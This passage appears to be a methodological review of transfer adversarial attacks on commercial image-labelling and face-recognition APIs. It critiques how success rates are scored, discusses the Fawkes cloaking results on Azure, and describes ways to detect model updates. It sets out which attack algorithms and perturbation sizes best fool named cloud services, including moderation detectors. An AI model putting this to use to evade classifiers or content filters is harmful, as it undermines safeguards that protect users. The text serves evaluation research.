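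The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* uses no surrogate. It succeeded on 70% of images after 5,000 calls to Cloud Vision, compared with 91% after 2.9 calls for Cai and colleagues, but an image counted as a success only if all of its original top three labels were gone. In the one example the paper shows, labels for camera equipment were replaced by labels for weapons. It is unknown how Cai and colleagues' images would score under the same rule.

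### Ordinary image changes as a control

Ordinary image processing can also change a cloud service's answer, without any computed adversarial perturbation. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) altered 100 cat photographs by adding random noise, setting 1% to 4% of the pixel values to fully dark or fully bright, rotating the image, or reducing it to grey or a single colour channel. They sent the altered images to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai and counted a success whenever the top label was not "cat".

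With suitable settings, the two kinds of noise succeeded almost every time on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about half the time on Amazon. Goodman and Wei also blended each cat with a busy background image. When the cat made up 10% to 20% of the blend, all four services misclassified nearly all the pictures, although people could still make out the cat at 20%. They cite an earlier finding that corrupting an average of 14.25% of an image with such dark and bright specks could fool Cloud Vision.

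Goodman and Wei did check the clean photographs. Google ranked "cat" first for 97 of 100, Amazon for 99, Clarifai for 97 and Microsoft for only 58. On Microsoft, 42% of the photographs therefore counted as successful attacks before they were altered. Some of those 42 may have had a true but different top label, such as "animal", as with the golden retriever.

These results do not show that noise would explain the rates in the transfer papers, because the changes were mostly far larger than 16 steps. The size of the random noise is also uncertain. Goodman and Wei call its lowest setting, 0.05, a variance, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 means a typical change of about 57 steps. But their formula uses the same number as a standard deviation, which would mean about 13 steps. Only the smaller size would be a fair comparison for an adversarial image with a budget of 16 steps.

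Given these results, every transfer test that counts a changed top label as success should include a noise control, which the Clarifai test also lacked. With a budget of 16, the tester can randomly raise or lower every pixel value by the full 16 steps and send the noisy photograph on the same day as the adversarial version. The tester can also resend the clean photograph in the adversarial image's file format, since compression alone may reorder labels that are nearly tied. If the top label changes for 5% of the resent photographs and 30% of the noisy ones, less of a 77% attack success rate can be attributed to the attack than if both controls give zero.

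Jia and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Liang and Xiao all report no noise control on Cloud Vision. The earlier attacks in their tables partly serve as one, because they had the same perturbation budget. In Zhu and colleagues' test, a standard attack removed the true class from the list for 50.6% of the images, and the new method did so for 86.6%. Even if any noise would have caused all of the standard attack's removals, it would not explain the new method's additional 36 points.

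Noise is less of a concern for targeted attacks, but even without noise, a broad list of acceptable labels can produce false successes. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) gives the labels it accepts for five intended classes. For "bulldog" it accepts "dog" and "companion dog", and the new method had its highest success rate, 61%. For "parachute" it accepts only "parachute", and the rate was 23%. The paper is also unclear about what counts as success, because the text counts an intended class that appears anywhere among ten labels, while the caption calls the same figures top-1 accuracy.

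The matching control is to score the clean photographs as if they were attacks. *S$^4$ST* (2024) did this for Baidu's service, one of the three it tested, and found the intended labels on none of the clean images. The check would matter more for a target such as "bulldog", because about one in eight ImageNet classes is a dog breed, and an unaltered photograph of a poodle would already count as a success.

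## Four cloud services, 2022: mapping labels and setting confidence thresholds

A published list of acceptable labels lets other researchers check how a team scored its attacks. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) drew up such lists for four services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition (Amazon's image-recognition service), Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They also set a minimum confidence for each service and ignored every label below it. An attack on a photograph of a baseball succeeds only if no accepted label for a baseball meets the minimum. Changing the top label is not enough by itself, although it was in several of the Google Cloud Vision tests.

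The 2022 study examined which conclusions from laboratory models also hold for commercial ones. It tested two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and classifying a face as male or female. Google offered no gender classification, so the second task covered only the other three services.

### How the adversarial images were made

Mao and colleagues combined surrogates and attack algorithms into 180 settings. Eighteen of the surrogates were ResNets, which varied in depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), in whether they were pretrained on all of ImageNet, and in training data (plain, randomly transformed or including adversarial images). Nine attack algorithms on each make 162 settings. The other 18 settings appear to be the same algorithms on two other network designs, VGG-16 and Inception V3. The paper gives a total of 36,000 adversarial images, but 180 settings with 200 photographs each would produce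 that many for each task.

For the object task, the 200 photographs came from ten ImageNet classes, 20 from each. The surrogates were trained on only these ten classes, with about 500 photographs per class, so each photograph had only nine possible wrong labels. In most of the earlier tests, the surrogates were trained on all 1,000 classes.

The perturbation budget was 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25 of 255 steps, compared with 16 in the main Google Cloud Vision tests. Mao and colleagues tried several values to find the largest change that people would not notice. They concede that some noise is visible at 0.1 and describe the experiment as a stress test.

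### Labels that do not correspond, and several answers at once

The paper shows a photograph of a baseball that AWS labeled "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three labels are reasonable, but a program that compares the top label with the ImageNet class "baseball" would mark the response wrong.

One difficulty is that the service's labels don't match the dataset's classes one to one. A label can be broader than the class, as "Sports" is here, or narrower, as when a service returns "gun" or "knife" for the class "weapon". In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues add a third case, a label with the same meaning but a different name, such as the Chinese word for "microphone".

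The other difficulty is that the service returns several labels for an image, while the dataset has only one. In the slides' example, the service labeled a photograph from the class "keyboard" as "cat" at 91%, "computer keyboard" at 89% and "computer monitor" at 80%. This is not a mistake if the picture shows a cat beside a computer.

Services also differ in how they present broader categories. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, the service returns a label's parent categories as separate labels. A detected car also yields "Vehicle" and "Transportation", and a tulip in the page's example gets "flower", "plant" and "tulip" with identical scores. If the service worked this way at the time, "Sports" probably appeared in the baseball response because "Baseball" did. In Baidu's documentation, each answer has a keyword and a confidence score, with the parent category in a separate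 field. A scoring program that reads only the keywords would pick up the broader category on AWS but not on Baidu.

### The matching rule applied to the baseball

Let P be a service's response, a set of pairs (l, s) in which l is a label and s its confidence. Let M_c be the mapping for class c, meaning the set of the service's labels that count as c, and let σ be the service's confidence threshold. Then

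$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \exists\,(l,s)\in P:\; s>\sigma \ \text{and}\ l\in M_c$$

In words, a class matches a response if at least one accepted label for that class has a confidence above the threshold. The outcome for the baseball photograph depends on both the threshold and the mapping:

| Labels accepted for "baseball" | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
|---|---|---|
| "Baseball" only | match | no match |
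| "Baseball" and "Sports" | match | match |

With the strict mapping and the 80% threshold, the service fails on the unaltered photograph, so an attack that changed nothing would count as a success.

Mao and colleagues apply the rule twice to each adversarial image, once with its true class, c_o, and once with c_t, the wrong class the surrogate gives it. The image counts as misclassified if c_o does not match the service's response, and as "matched" if c_t matches the response. They divide both counts by the number of adversarial images they sent. They also calculate a matching rate for untargeted images, using whatever wrong class the surrogate gave.

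An image can meet both conditions or only one. Suppose the surrogate labels an adversarial version of the keyboard photograph as a cat. If the service's answer has not changed, the image still counts as matched, because the service already returned "cat" for the original photograph.

### Choosing the mappings and thresholds

Mao and colleagues built the mappings by hand. For each class and service, they read all the responses to the unaltered photographs of that class and picked out the relevant labels. They published the 40 mappings (ten classes for each of four services) with their code. The slides show parts of two mappings. For "baseball" they accepted "Baseball", "Baseball Glove", "Baseball Bat", "Team Sport" and "Athlete", among others. For "engine" they accepted "Engine", "Motor", "Motorcycle", "Van", "Car" and "Race Car".

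Working from real responses has a clear advantage over guessing, since nobody outside the company has the full list of labels. But it limits the mapping to labels that appeared on clean photographs. If the service returns "Ball" for an altered photograph of a baseball but never did for a clean one, the scoring program counts a misclassification even though the label is correct.

To set the thresholds, the researchers measured each service's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs at a range of values. They wanted to discard as many low-confidence labels as possible without losing much accuracy. Google and AWS gave high scores to most of the labels they returned, so a threshold of 50% reduced their accuracy only slightly. The same threshold would have discarded correct answers from Alibaba and Baidu, which gave low scores to many labels, so the researchers chose 10% for both.

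No single threshold would be fair to all four services, because their scores don't mean the same thing. Ilyas and colleagues observed that Google's scores do not even seem to be probabilities.

The 50% threshold may also have had no effect on two of the services. AWS now omits labels with confidence below 55% unless the customer requests another minimum, and Google omits those at 50% or less. If these defaults applied during the study and the researchers kept them, the services had already removed every label that the threshold would have excluded.

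Mao and colleagues chose the thresholds for their ten classes and advise anyone who tests other classes to repeat the search.

### Proposition 1: mappings that are too narrow or too broad

Since people choose the mappings, Mao and colleagues ask how a poor choice would affect the two rates. Let D be the set of all labels that really are acceptable for a class, M the set that the researchers accepted, and S the set of labels in one response whose confidence is above the threshold. The class matches the response if S and M share at least one label.

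Suppose M is too narrow, so that every label in M is also in D but some labels in D are missing from M. Then

$$S\cap M \subseteq S\cap D$$

Every response that matches under M also matches under D, but some match only under D. Fewer images therefore match their true class under M, so the measured misclassification rate is at least as high as the correct one. Fewer images also match the surrogate's wrong class, so the measured matching rate is no higher than the correct one.

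If M is too broad and contains all of D plus some unsuitable labels, the measured misclassification rate is too low or exactly right, and the measured matching rate is too high or exactly right.

Suppose an API is given 100 adversarial photographs of baseballs and still returns "Baseball" for 70, only "Sports" for 15 and nothing relevant for 15. The misclassification rate is 30% under a narrow mapping that leaves out "Sports" and 15% under a broad mapping that includes it. Now suppose the API is given 100 photographs of other objects that the surrogate labels as baseballs, and it returns "Baseball" for 2 and only "Sports" for 6. The matching rate is 2% under the narrow mapping and 8% under the broad one.

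The proposition does not determine the direction of the overall error when a mapping omits some good labels and includes some bad ones, because the two mistakes have opposite effects. Raising the confidence threshold removes labels from S, so by the same reasoning the misclassification rate cannot fall and the matching rate cannot rise.

Mao and colleagues think their mappings omit very few acceptable labels, but they acknowledge that some are too broad. The mapping for "baseball", for example, contains "sports". They argue that this does little harm because the matching rates are small anyway and most of the misclassification rates are clearly above zero. This argument works for misclassification, since a broad mapping can only cause successful attacks to be missed. It is weaker for the claim that targeted attacks work on these services, because a broad mapping inflates the matching rate,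 which is the evidence for that claim.

### Average rates and two different orders

The paper gives each service's average over the 162 ResNet settings, which is the rate an attacker could expect from a setting picked at random.

| Service | Threshold | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
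| Alibaba | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These averages include weak attacks, so they will usually be lower than the rate a paper reports for its own best method. For example, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (Zhu, 2023) reports 64.8% on Baidu's service for a single attack. The gap between that figure and 19.3% does not show that the service became easier to mislead.

From most to least vulnerable, the services rank Google, Baidu, AWS, Alibaba by misclassification rate. By matching rate, Baidu and Alibaba swap places, making the order Google, Alibaba, AWS, Baidu. Mao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between AWS and Alibaba on misclassification, or between Google and Alibaba on matching.

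Alibaba's matching rate is higher than its misclassification rate, so at least 3.3% of the images sent to it, or about a third of its matches, must have matched the surrogate's wrong class while the service still recognised the true one. Some of these responses may have resembled the one for the cat and the keyboard, in which both labels are true.

The gender task needs no mapping, because a face is classified as one of two values and the researchers took whichever had the higher confidence. Even so, the services' order depends on the direction of the error:

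| Service | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| Baidu | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 2.8% | 3.6% |

A different order under a different measure is therefore not always the fault of a mapping.

Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these results because they come from ten classes and hand-made mappings. Yet in the same passage they call Alibaba good at resisting untargeted attacks and Baidu good at resisting targeted ones. Their warning is the better guide, because each service's rate depends on its model and on the mapping and threshold the researchers chose for it. In their statistical analysis, the choice of service accounts for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates between settings, but the analysis cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the mapping and threshold.

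The reported standard errors, about 0.4 percentage points for each average misclassification rate, also understate the uncertainty. The calculation treats the 648 combinations of setting and service as independent observations, but all of them used the same 200 photographs. A different choice of ten classes could raise or lower all the results for a service together.

### Errors on the unaltered photographs

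Mao and colleagues calculate their rates over all the adversarial images they sent, and they do not describe excluding photographs that a service had failed to recognise before alteration. They report the services' clean accuracy only as curves in a plot and call it similar across services, so readers have to estimate how much errors on unaltered photographs affect the rates.

Let e be the share of unaltered photographs on which the service fails under the same rule, and r the attack's success rate on the photographs that the service had recognised. If every photograph that failed when clean also fails after the alteration, the reported rate is

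$$R = e + (1-e)\,r$$

If we assume a clean error e of 5%, Google's 23.2% would correspond to an r of about 19%, Alibaba's 6.4% to 1.5%, and AWS's 7.1% to 2.2%. A small clean error therefore hardly matters for Google but could account for most of the result on the other two.

As a rough check, the table shows the average rates of the nine attack algorithms over the four services, calculated from the paper's regression for the ResNet surrogates.

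| Algorithm | How it alters the image | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | one full step towards the surrogate's least likely class | 22% | 6% |
| FGSM | one full step away from the true class | 21% | 9% |
| RFGSM | a random change, then a step away from the true class | 14% | 9% |
| PGD | ten small steps away from the true class | 14% | 9% |
| LLC | small steps towards the least likely class | 14% | 4% |
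| UAP | one perturbation for all images | 14% | 7% |
| CW2 | a minimal change that produces a chosen wrong class | 9% | 4% |
| BLB | a minimal change that produces a chosen wrong class | 9% | 4% |
| DeepFool | a minimal change that produces any wrong class | 9% | 8% |

CW2, BLB and DeepFool search for the smallest change that misleads the surrogate, and all three reach about 9%. One explanation is that such small changes barely affect the services, and the 9% is mostly errors the services would make on unmodified images. If so, FGSM's contribution is closer to 12 points than to 21.

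The matching rates suggest a similar problem. DeepFool matches about twice as often as CW2, although both make small changes. DeepFool pushes a photograph into the surrogate's nearest wrong class, which may describe something actually in the picture. Attacks that target the least likely class match less often, which fits this explanation. Scoring the clean photographs against the same wrong classes could test it.

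Mao and colleagues found that photographs the surrogate misclassifies without any alteration make better adversarial images. For every algorithm and service, images made from these photographs misled the service at least as often as images made from the others. Clean errors also complicate this finding, because a photograph that is hard for the surrogate is probably hard for the service too, and the service may have misclassified it before it was altered.

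*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) dealt with this problem by testing only images that the services had classified correctly with high confidence. It studied detectors for pornographic and violent pictures, which can have very high error rates even on unaltered images. Google's detector recognised 90 of 100 pornographic images but only 30 of 100 violent ones. Without the filter, the 70 violent images it missed would have counted as successful attacks before being altered.

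### Random changes that fooled a surrogate

Mao and colleagues also made adversarial images without using a surrogate's gradients. They raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1 at random and tested the result on the surrogate. If the surrogate still gave the right answer, they drew a new random pattern, up to 1,000 times. They then sent the images that fooled the surrogate to the services.

| Service | Random changes that fooled a surrogate | Average of the 162 ResNet settings |
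|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| AWS | 16.5% | 7.1% |

The four rates for random changes average 29%, higher than the 21% for FGSM, although the FGSM images had the same maximum change and were made using the surrogate's gradient. Random changes of this size therefore do a lot of damage, as Liu and colleagues' local noise tests also suggested.

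*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017), the source of the earlier finding about dark and bright specks, reports that corrupting 35% of the pixels always fooled the service. Mao and colleagues' changes are a better comparison for a transfer attack because they stay within the attack's perturbation budget.

However, the random-sign images are not a pure noise control, because they were selected using the surrogate. A photograph that the surrogate already misclassifies would probably pass at the first attempt, while one it recognises easily might never pass. The images sent to the services may therefore have come disproportionately from difficult photographs. The paper does not report how many of the 200 photographs produced an image. A noise control without selection would separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the selection.

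Mao and colleagues ran the experiment to test an idea about the size of the changes made to an image. Two attacks can meet the same limit on the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm) and still differ greatly in total change (the L2 norm, which is proportional to the root mean square). FGSM and the random-sign method change essentially every pixel value by the full 0.1, which produces the largest total change the limit allows. An attack that takes many small steps can leave some pixels changed by much less than 0.1.

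Across their images, the total change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with misclassification, and the largest change had one of at most 0.41. Since the two sizes are themselves correlated at 0.51, they calculated how much of the second relation remains once the first is taken out. With all quantities scaled to a standard deviation of one, the remainder is

$$\rho(L_\infty, Y) - \rho(L_2, L_\infty)\,\rho(L_2, Y)$$

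where ρ is a correlation and Y the misclassification rate. In round numbers this is 0.41 − 0.51 × 0.8, or roughly zero, and the paper's values for the four services lie between −0.04 and −0.07.

Two attacks with the same stated budget can alter the image by very different amounts. A fair comparison would also report the root mean square change, or make it equal for both attacks.

### Laboratory conclusions on commercial services

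Several earlier studies had compared attacks on local models, and Mao and colleagues checked six of their conclusions.

| Conclusion from local models | Result on the four services |
|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily and targeted ones almost never | held in part |
| FGSM transfers at least as well as PGD, and PGD at least as well as CW | held |
| Simpler surrogates are better | did not hold |
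| Images made on VGG models transfer widely, and others rarely outside their own family | did not hold |
| A larger limit on the change to any pixel value greatly improves transfer | held in part |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores improves transfer | did not hold |

The evidence against the first conclusion is weak. Mao and colleagues point out that the matching rate was above zero on every service. But CW2 and BLB, the algorithms that target a chosen class, matched on only about 4% of images, and some of those images may have matched before the attack. Liu and colleagues found a similar rate, 2%, on Clarifai for images made with a single surrogate.

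FGSM still outperformed PGD, and Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer badly when they exploit too many details of the surrogate. The difference in total change is another possible reason. Mao and colleagues also note that their results apply only to the parameters they chose. PGD ran for ten steps, and according to Zhao and colleagues, targeted images need far more.

The effect of surrogate depth depended on the model family. The depth of a ResNet made no measurable difference on the four services. Among VGG models, the 16-layer surrogate raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over the 11-layer one, while the 13-layer and 19-layer ones brought no gain. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth can do better than both simpler and deeper ones, but one good result from a VGG model is modest support for a general rule. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023),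 a later paper on what attackers can realistically know, repeats their findings that simple surrogates do not necessarily help and that no architecture dominates.

κ is the gap between the surrogate's highest raw score and the next one. An attacker can require a large κ in the hope that the image will mislead other models too. However, doubling all the raw scores would double κ without changing any of the surrogate's answers. Mao and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the two probabilities, which is much less sensitive to such scaling. The probability gap predicted success on the services (p = 0.002), but κ did not (p = 0.303).

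Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5% more accurate, but they lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. This contradicts the simple idea that a surrogate works better the more it resembles the target, because both rates should have risen if pretraining made surrogates more like the services' models. Both effects were small compared with that of the algorithm, the most influential factor the attacker could control.

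### Payment and notice to the companies

Mao and colleagues sent their images through the official interfaces and paid the normal fees. They told the companies about the experiment and asked them not to use the uploaded images in any form. AWS and Baidu confirmed, but the paper mentions no reply from Google or Alibaba.

The request protects later tests as well as the companies. According to the paper, Amazon says that it continues to learn from new data. If a company trained its model on the adversarial images, a researcher who sent them again would be testing a model that had already seen them. Advance notice can also affect the first test, because the company could respond differently. The paper does not specify whether the companies heard about the experiment before or after the images arrived.

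## Face recognition services, and how often commercial APIs change

Companies replace the models behind their services, so an attack that works one year may fail the next. For example, in 2020 a tool called Fawkes stopped Microsoft's Azure Face service from recognising a person in any of 32 test photographs. In January 2021 two students tried a released version of the tool on the same service, which recognised the person every time.

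### Altering the photographs that a service stores

A customer of a face recognition service first uploads labelled photographs of each person, a step called enrolment. A neural network, the feature extractor, turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar faces get similar embeddings. When a new photograph arrives, the service looks for the enrolled person whose embeddings are closest to that of the new photograph.

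Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed *Fawkes* for people whose photographs a company might collect from the web to build a face database. The user adds a slight change, called a cloak, to each photograph before posting it. When the company enrols the cloaked photographs under the user's real name, its system should later fail to match an unaltered photograph of the user, such as one from a street camera. In the tests of image-labelling services, researchers instead altered the picture that the service had to classify.

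Let Φ be a feature extractor that the user can run, x the user's photograph, x_T a photograph of someone else, and δ the cloak. In slightly simplified notation, Fawkes solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\, \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

The cloaked picture still looks like the user, but its embedding is close to the other person's. The limit ρ applies to a measure of how different two images look to people, so it cannot be compared directly with a budget of 16 pixel steps.

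This is a transfer attack, because Φ is a surrogate for the service's hidden extractor. However, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the order of events favours the service. Once a company has collected a cloaked picture, the user can't improve the cloak, but the company can later run a better model on it. Someone who alters the test image instead can at least make a new one after the service changes.

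### Fawkes on Azure, Amazon and Face++

Shan and colleagues took 82 photographs of one member of their team. They enrolled 50 with each service and tested it on the other 32, which were unaltered. They made "normal" cloaks with a standard feature extractor and "robust" cloaks with the same extractor after further training on adversarial images. They measured success as the share of test photographs that the service failed to identify as the team member.

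| Service | No cloak | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the "no cloak" column, which is the clean baseline, each service recognised the person in every photograph. The 95% Wilson interval is 89% to 100% for 32 successes out of 32, and 20% to 52% for Amazon's 34% (11 of 32). These intervals account only for the choice of photographs of one person, and another person's face might give quite different rates.

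Normal cloaks had a 0% success rate against Face++, while robust cloaks succeeded on every test photograph. Shan and colleagues interpret the 0% as a sign that Face++ is extremely robust. Given the robust cloaks' success, the surrogate used to make the normal cloaks may instead have been a poor match for the Face++ model.

Protection also depends on how many other people are enrolled, because a system that chooses among enrolled people can only misidentify someone if there is another person to choose. In a local test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the system to more than 99% with more than six. The paper does not say how many people were enrolled in the commercial services. Amazon's service works differently, computing a similarity score for each enrolled person and returning a match if the score passes a threshold. The paper does not give the threshold either.

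All 50 enrolled photographs were cloaked, which favours the attack. In local tests, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked.

A second tool followed in January 2021. It also alters photographs before the user posts them, using several face recognition models together as surrogates. *LowKey* (2021) describes the tool as highly effective against commercial services, but says that it does not always protect users and that specially built robust systems may get around it.

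### The Azure retest of January 2021

Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, repeated the Azure test with 101 photographs of one author. They enrolled 70 of these along with pictures of 40 other people, and tested with the remaining 31. They used Fawkes 0.3.1 at three strengths.

| Cloak on the enrolled photographs | Test photographs identified | Average confidence |
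|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 31 | 96.6% |
| Weakest | 31 of 31 | 93.1% |
| Medium | 31 of 31 | 88.9% |
| Strongest | 31 of 31 | 79.3% |

By the success measure of 2020, protection was 0% at every strength. Enrolling 83 more people made no difference at medium strength.

The cloaks did lower the service's confidence, and stronger cloaks lowered it more. Janssen and Carton could not find out what confidence Azure requires by default before it reports a match. With the strongest cloak, no test photograph scored above about 89%, so a customer who required 90% would have seen 100% protection in the same responses. At that threshold, most photographs would probably still have matched enrolled pictures that had no cloak.

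On 28 January 2021 the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed the model behind Azure's face recognition. Janssen and Carton quote the notice, in which the team also wrote that the model seemed to have been trained to "lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in circulation, but gave no figures. Emily Wenger, one of the tool's developers, was less definite in an interview reported by the Indian news organisation NDTV, saying "We don't know what happened." According to the same report, the team later updated Fawkes so that it could mislead Azure again.

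### Three explanations for the fall

The developers' notice supports the view that protection fell after an update. The drop from 100% to 0% is only weak evidence of that, because the two tests used different people, photographs and tools. Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 optimisation steps per cloak in their paper, while the strongest setting in the student test ran at most 500. Neither paper reports testing the same cloaked photographs on the service before and after the change.

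Microsoft could have trained its model against Fawkes, as the notice suggests. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that this is easy for anyone who can run the tool. They applied Fawkes and LowKey to public photographs of celebrities and retrained a feature extractor to recognise the same person with and without the alterations. Before retraining, the extractor misidentified users of the tools in 55% to 77% of their unaltered test photographs, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, the tools gave their users no advantage.

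An ordinary improvement to the model could have had the same effect. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, worked perfectly against the extractor it uses to make its cloaks and transferred to several older ones. It failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against an extractor that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, OpenAI's general image-and-text model. None of these models had been trained to resist the tools.

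The released tool may also have been weaker than the one in the paper. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that version 0.3 substantially raised the error rate of only one extractor, the one it used to make its cloaks. It failed even on extractors published years before the tool. They did not test any commercial service, but their result makes it plausible that version 0.3.1 would have failed on Azure even if Azure had not been updated.

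Microsoft's *Specify a face recognition model* lists four recognition models that a developer can request by name, including "recognition_01" from 2017, "recognition_02" from 2019 and "recognition_03" from 2020. In an earlier Microsoft specification of the interface, "recognition_01" is the default when a request names no model. Neither test paper identifies the recognition model tested. If both teams used the default, and Microsoft had not altered the model behind that name, they tested the same model and an update cannot explain the difference. Enrolling the same cloaked photographs separately under each model name would have shown how much the version mattered.

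Outsiders can no longer easily run that comparison. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, existing customers lost access to facial recognition after 30 June 2023 unless the company had approved their application.

### The same images on later models

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also measured how a fixed set of adversarial images performs as models change. They made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs on four models available in 2015, with a budget of 16 steps, and tested them on models published between 2015 and 2020. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, gives the success rate on photographs that the model first classified correctly. It assumes that the model's errors on clean photographs persist after the alteration.

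| Model | Published | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% | 86% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 79% | 29% | 63% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

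If a service had replaced ResNet-101 with ViT-16 and kept the same list of labels, the success rate of these images would have dropped from 89% to 31%. A reader comparing tests from before and after the replacement might conclude that the later test used a weaker attack.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the old images nearly ineffective against later models. That description fits the top-five results better than the top-label results. ViT-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 97% to 86%, but when only the top label counts, the images still misled it on almost a third of the photographs it had classified correctly. Age is not the only cause of the decline. The images were less effective against the 2018 model in the table than against the 2019 one, and ResNet-101 was closely related to one of the four surrogates.

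### Measurements of change in hosted models

Outsiders can look for changes by sending a service the same test data at different times. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) tested commercial prediction APIs this way and found significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases. Predictions became significantly worse on several datasets.

It measures the change in the confusion matrix, a table that records how often the service gives each possible answer for each true class. This can reveal changes that overall accuracy hides. Suppose a service recognises 90 of 100 dogs and 80 of 100 cats one year, and 80 dogs and 90 cats the next. Its accuracy is 85% both times. But a researcher who attacks only dog photographs would see accuracy on the clean images drop from 90% to 80%, and the attack's success rate over all the dog photographs would probably rise even if the attack had not improved.

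Filling in the table takes many paid requests, because even ten classes give 100 combinations of true class and answer. *Did the Model Change?* therefore proposes MASA, an algorithm that uses the responses so far to decide what to sample next. MASA needed up to 90% fewer samples than random selection to reach an accurate estimate.

*HAPI* (2022) is a public record of this kind of test. It contains 1,761,417 responses, collected between 2020 and 2022, from image tagging, speech recognition and text analysis services run by Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. Several services became less accurate on particular datasets. Others kept the same overall accuracy but began making errors on different kinds of data.

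The HAPI record has gaps and inconsistencies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which reuses part of HAPI, found no Face++ predictions for one dataset in 2022 and substituted those from 2021. It also dropped a dataset in which one provider had conflicting predictions for the same example in the same period. The HAPI data it used has one set of predictions per year for each dataset and service, so it can't show in which month a service changed or how many times it changed within a year.

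*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of the chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including visual reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to chance if the two kinds were equally common, while GPT-3.5 improved. Chen and colleagues say GPT-4 declined partly because it became less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A change in how a model responds to one style of question can therefore look like a loss of ability, and the wording of the question sent with an adversarial image could affect the results in the same way.

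Comparing two named versions shows that they differ, but not whether either changed after its release. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. Frequent records narrow down when a change happened.

None of these studies sent adversarial images to the models. They show that commercial models change, sometimes within three months, but they don't estimate how much a typical update affects an attack's success rate.

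### Detecting a change when the answers vary

Some services always return the same result for the same input. Janssen and Carton noticed this on Azure, so they ran each test only once. If such a service later gives a different answer for the same file and settings, the service has changed.

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different replies to the same prompt don't show that the model has changed. A tester has to check whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, which statisticians call two-sample testing. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies this approach to language-model APIs. It compares candidate tests and publishes a million replies from five models, some from compressed or watermarked versions and some from different APIs.

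A simple test of this type works as follows:

1. Fix the image file, the question and every setting that the service offers.
2. Send the request n times on the first date and m times on the second, and save the replies a₁ to a_n and b₁ to b_m.
3. Choose a distance d between two replies, such as the share of words that appear in only one of them, and compute

$$D = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} d(a_i,b_j) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} d(a_i,a_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} d(b_i,b_j)$$

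4. Mix all the replies, divide them at random into groups of n and m, and compute D again. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Count how often the random groups give a D at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, conclude that the service changed.

D is close to zero when replies from different dates are about as similar as replies from the same date.

Suppose a tester sends a photograph of a baseball 20 times on each of two dates. The chat model names the baseball in 18 replies on the first date and 11 on the second. If d is 0 when two replies agree on whether to name the baseball and 1 when they disagree, D is about 0.25. Splitting the 40 replies at random into two groups of 20 gives a value this large about 3% of the time, so the tester would conclude that the service changed. With ten replies per date, a difference as large as 9 against 6 would come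 up by chance about 30% of the time, which is too often to conclude that the service changed.

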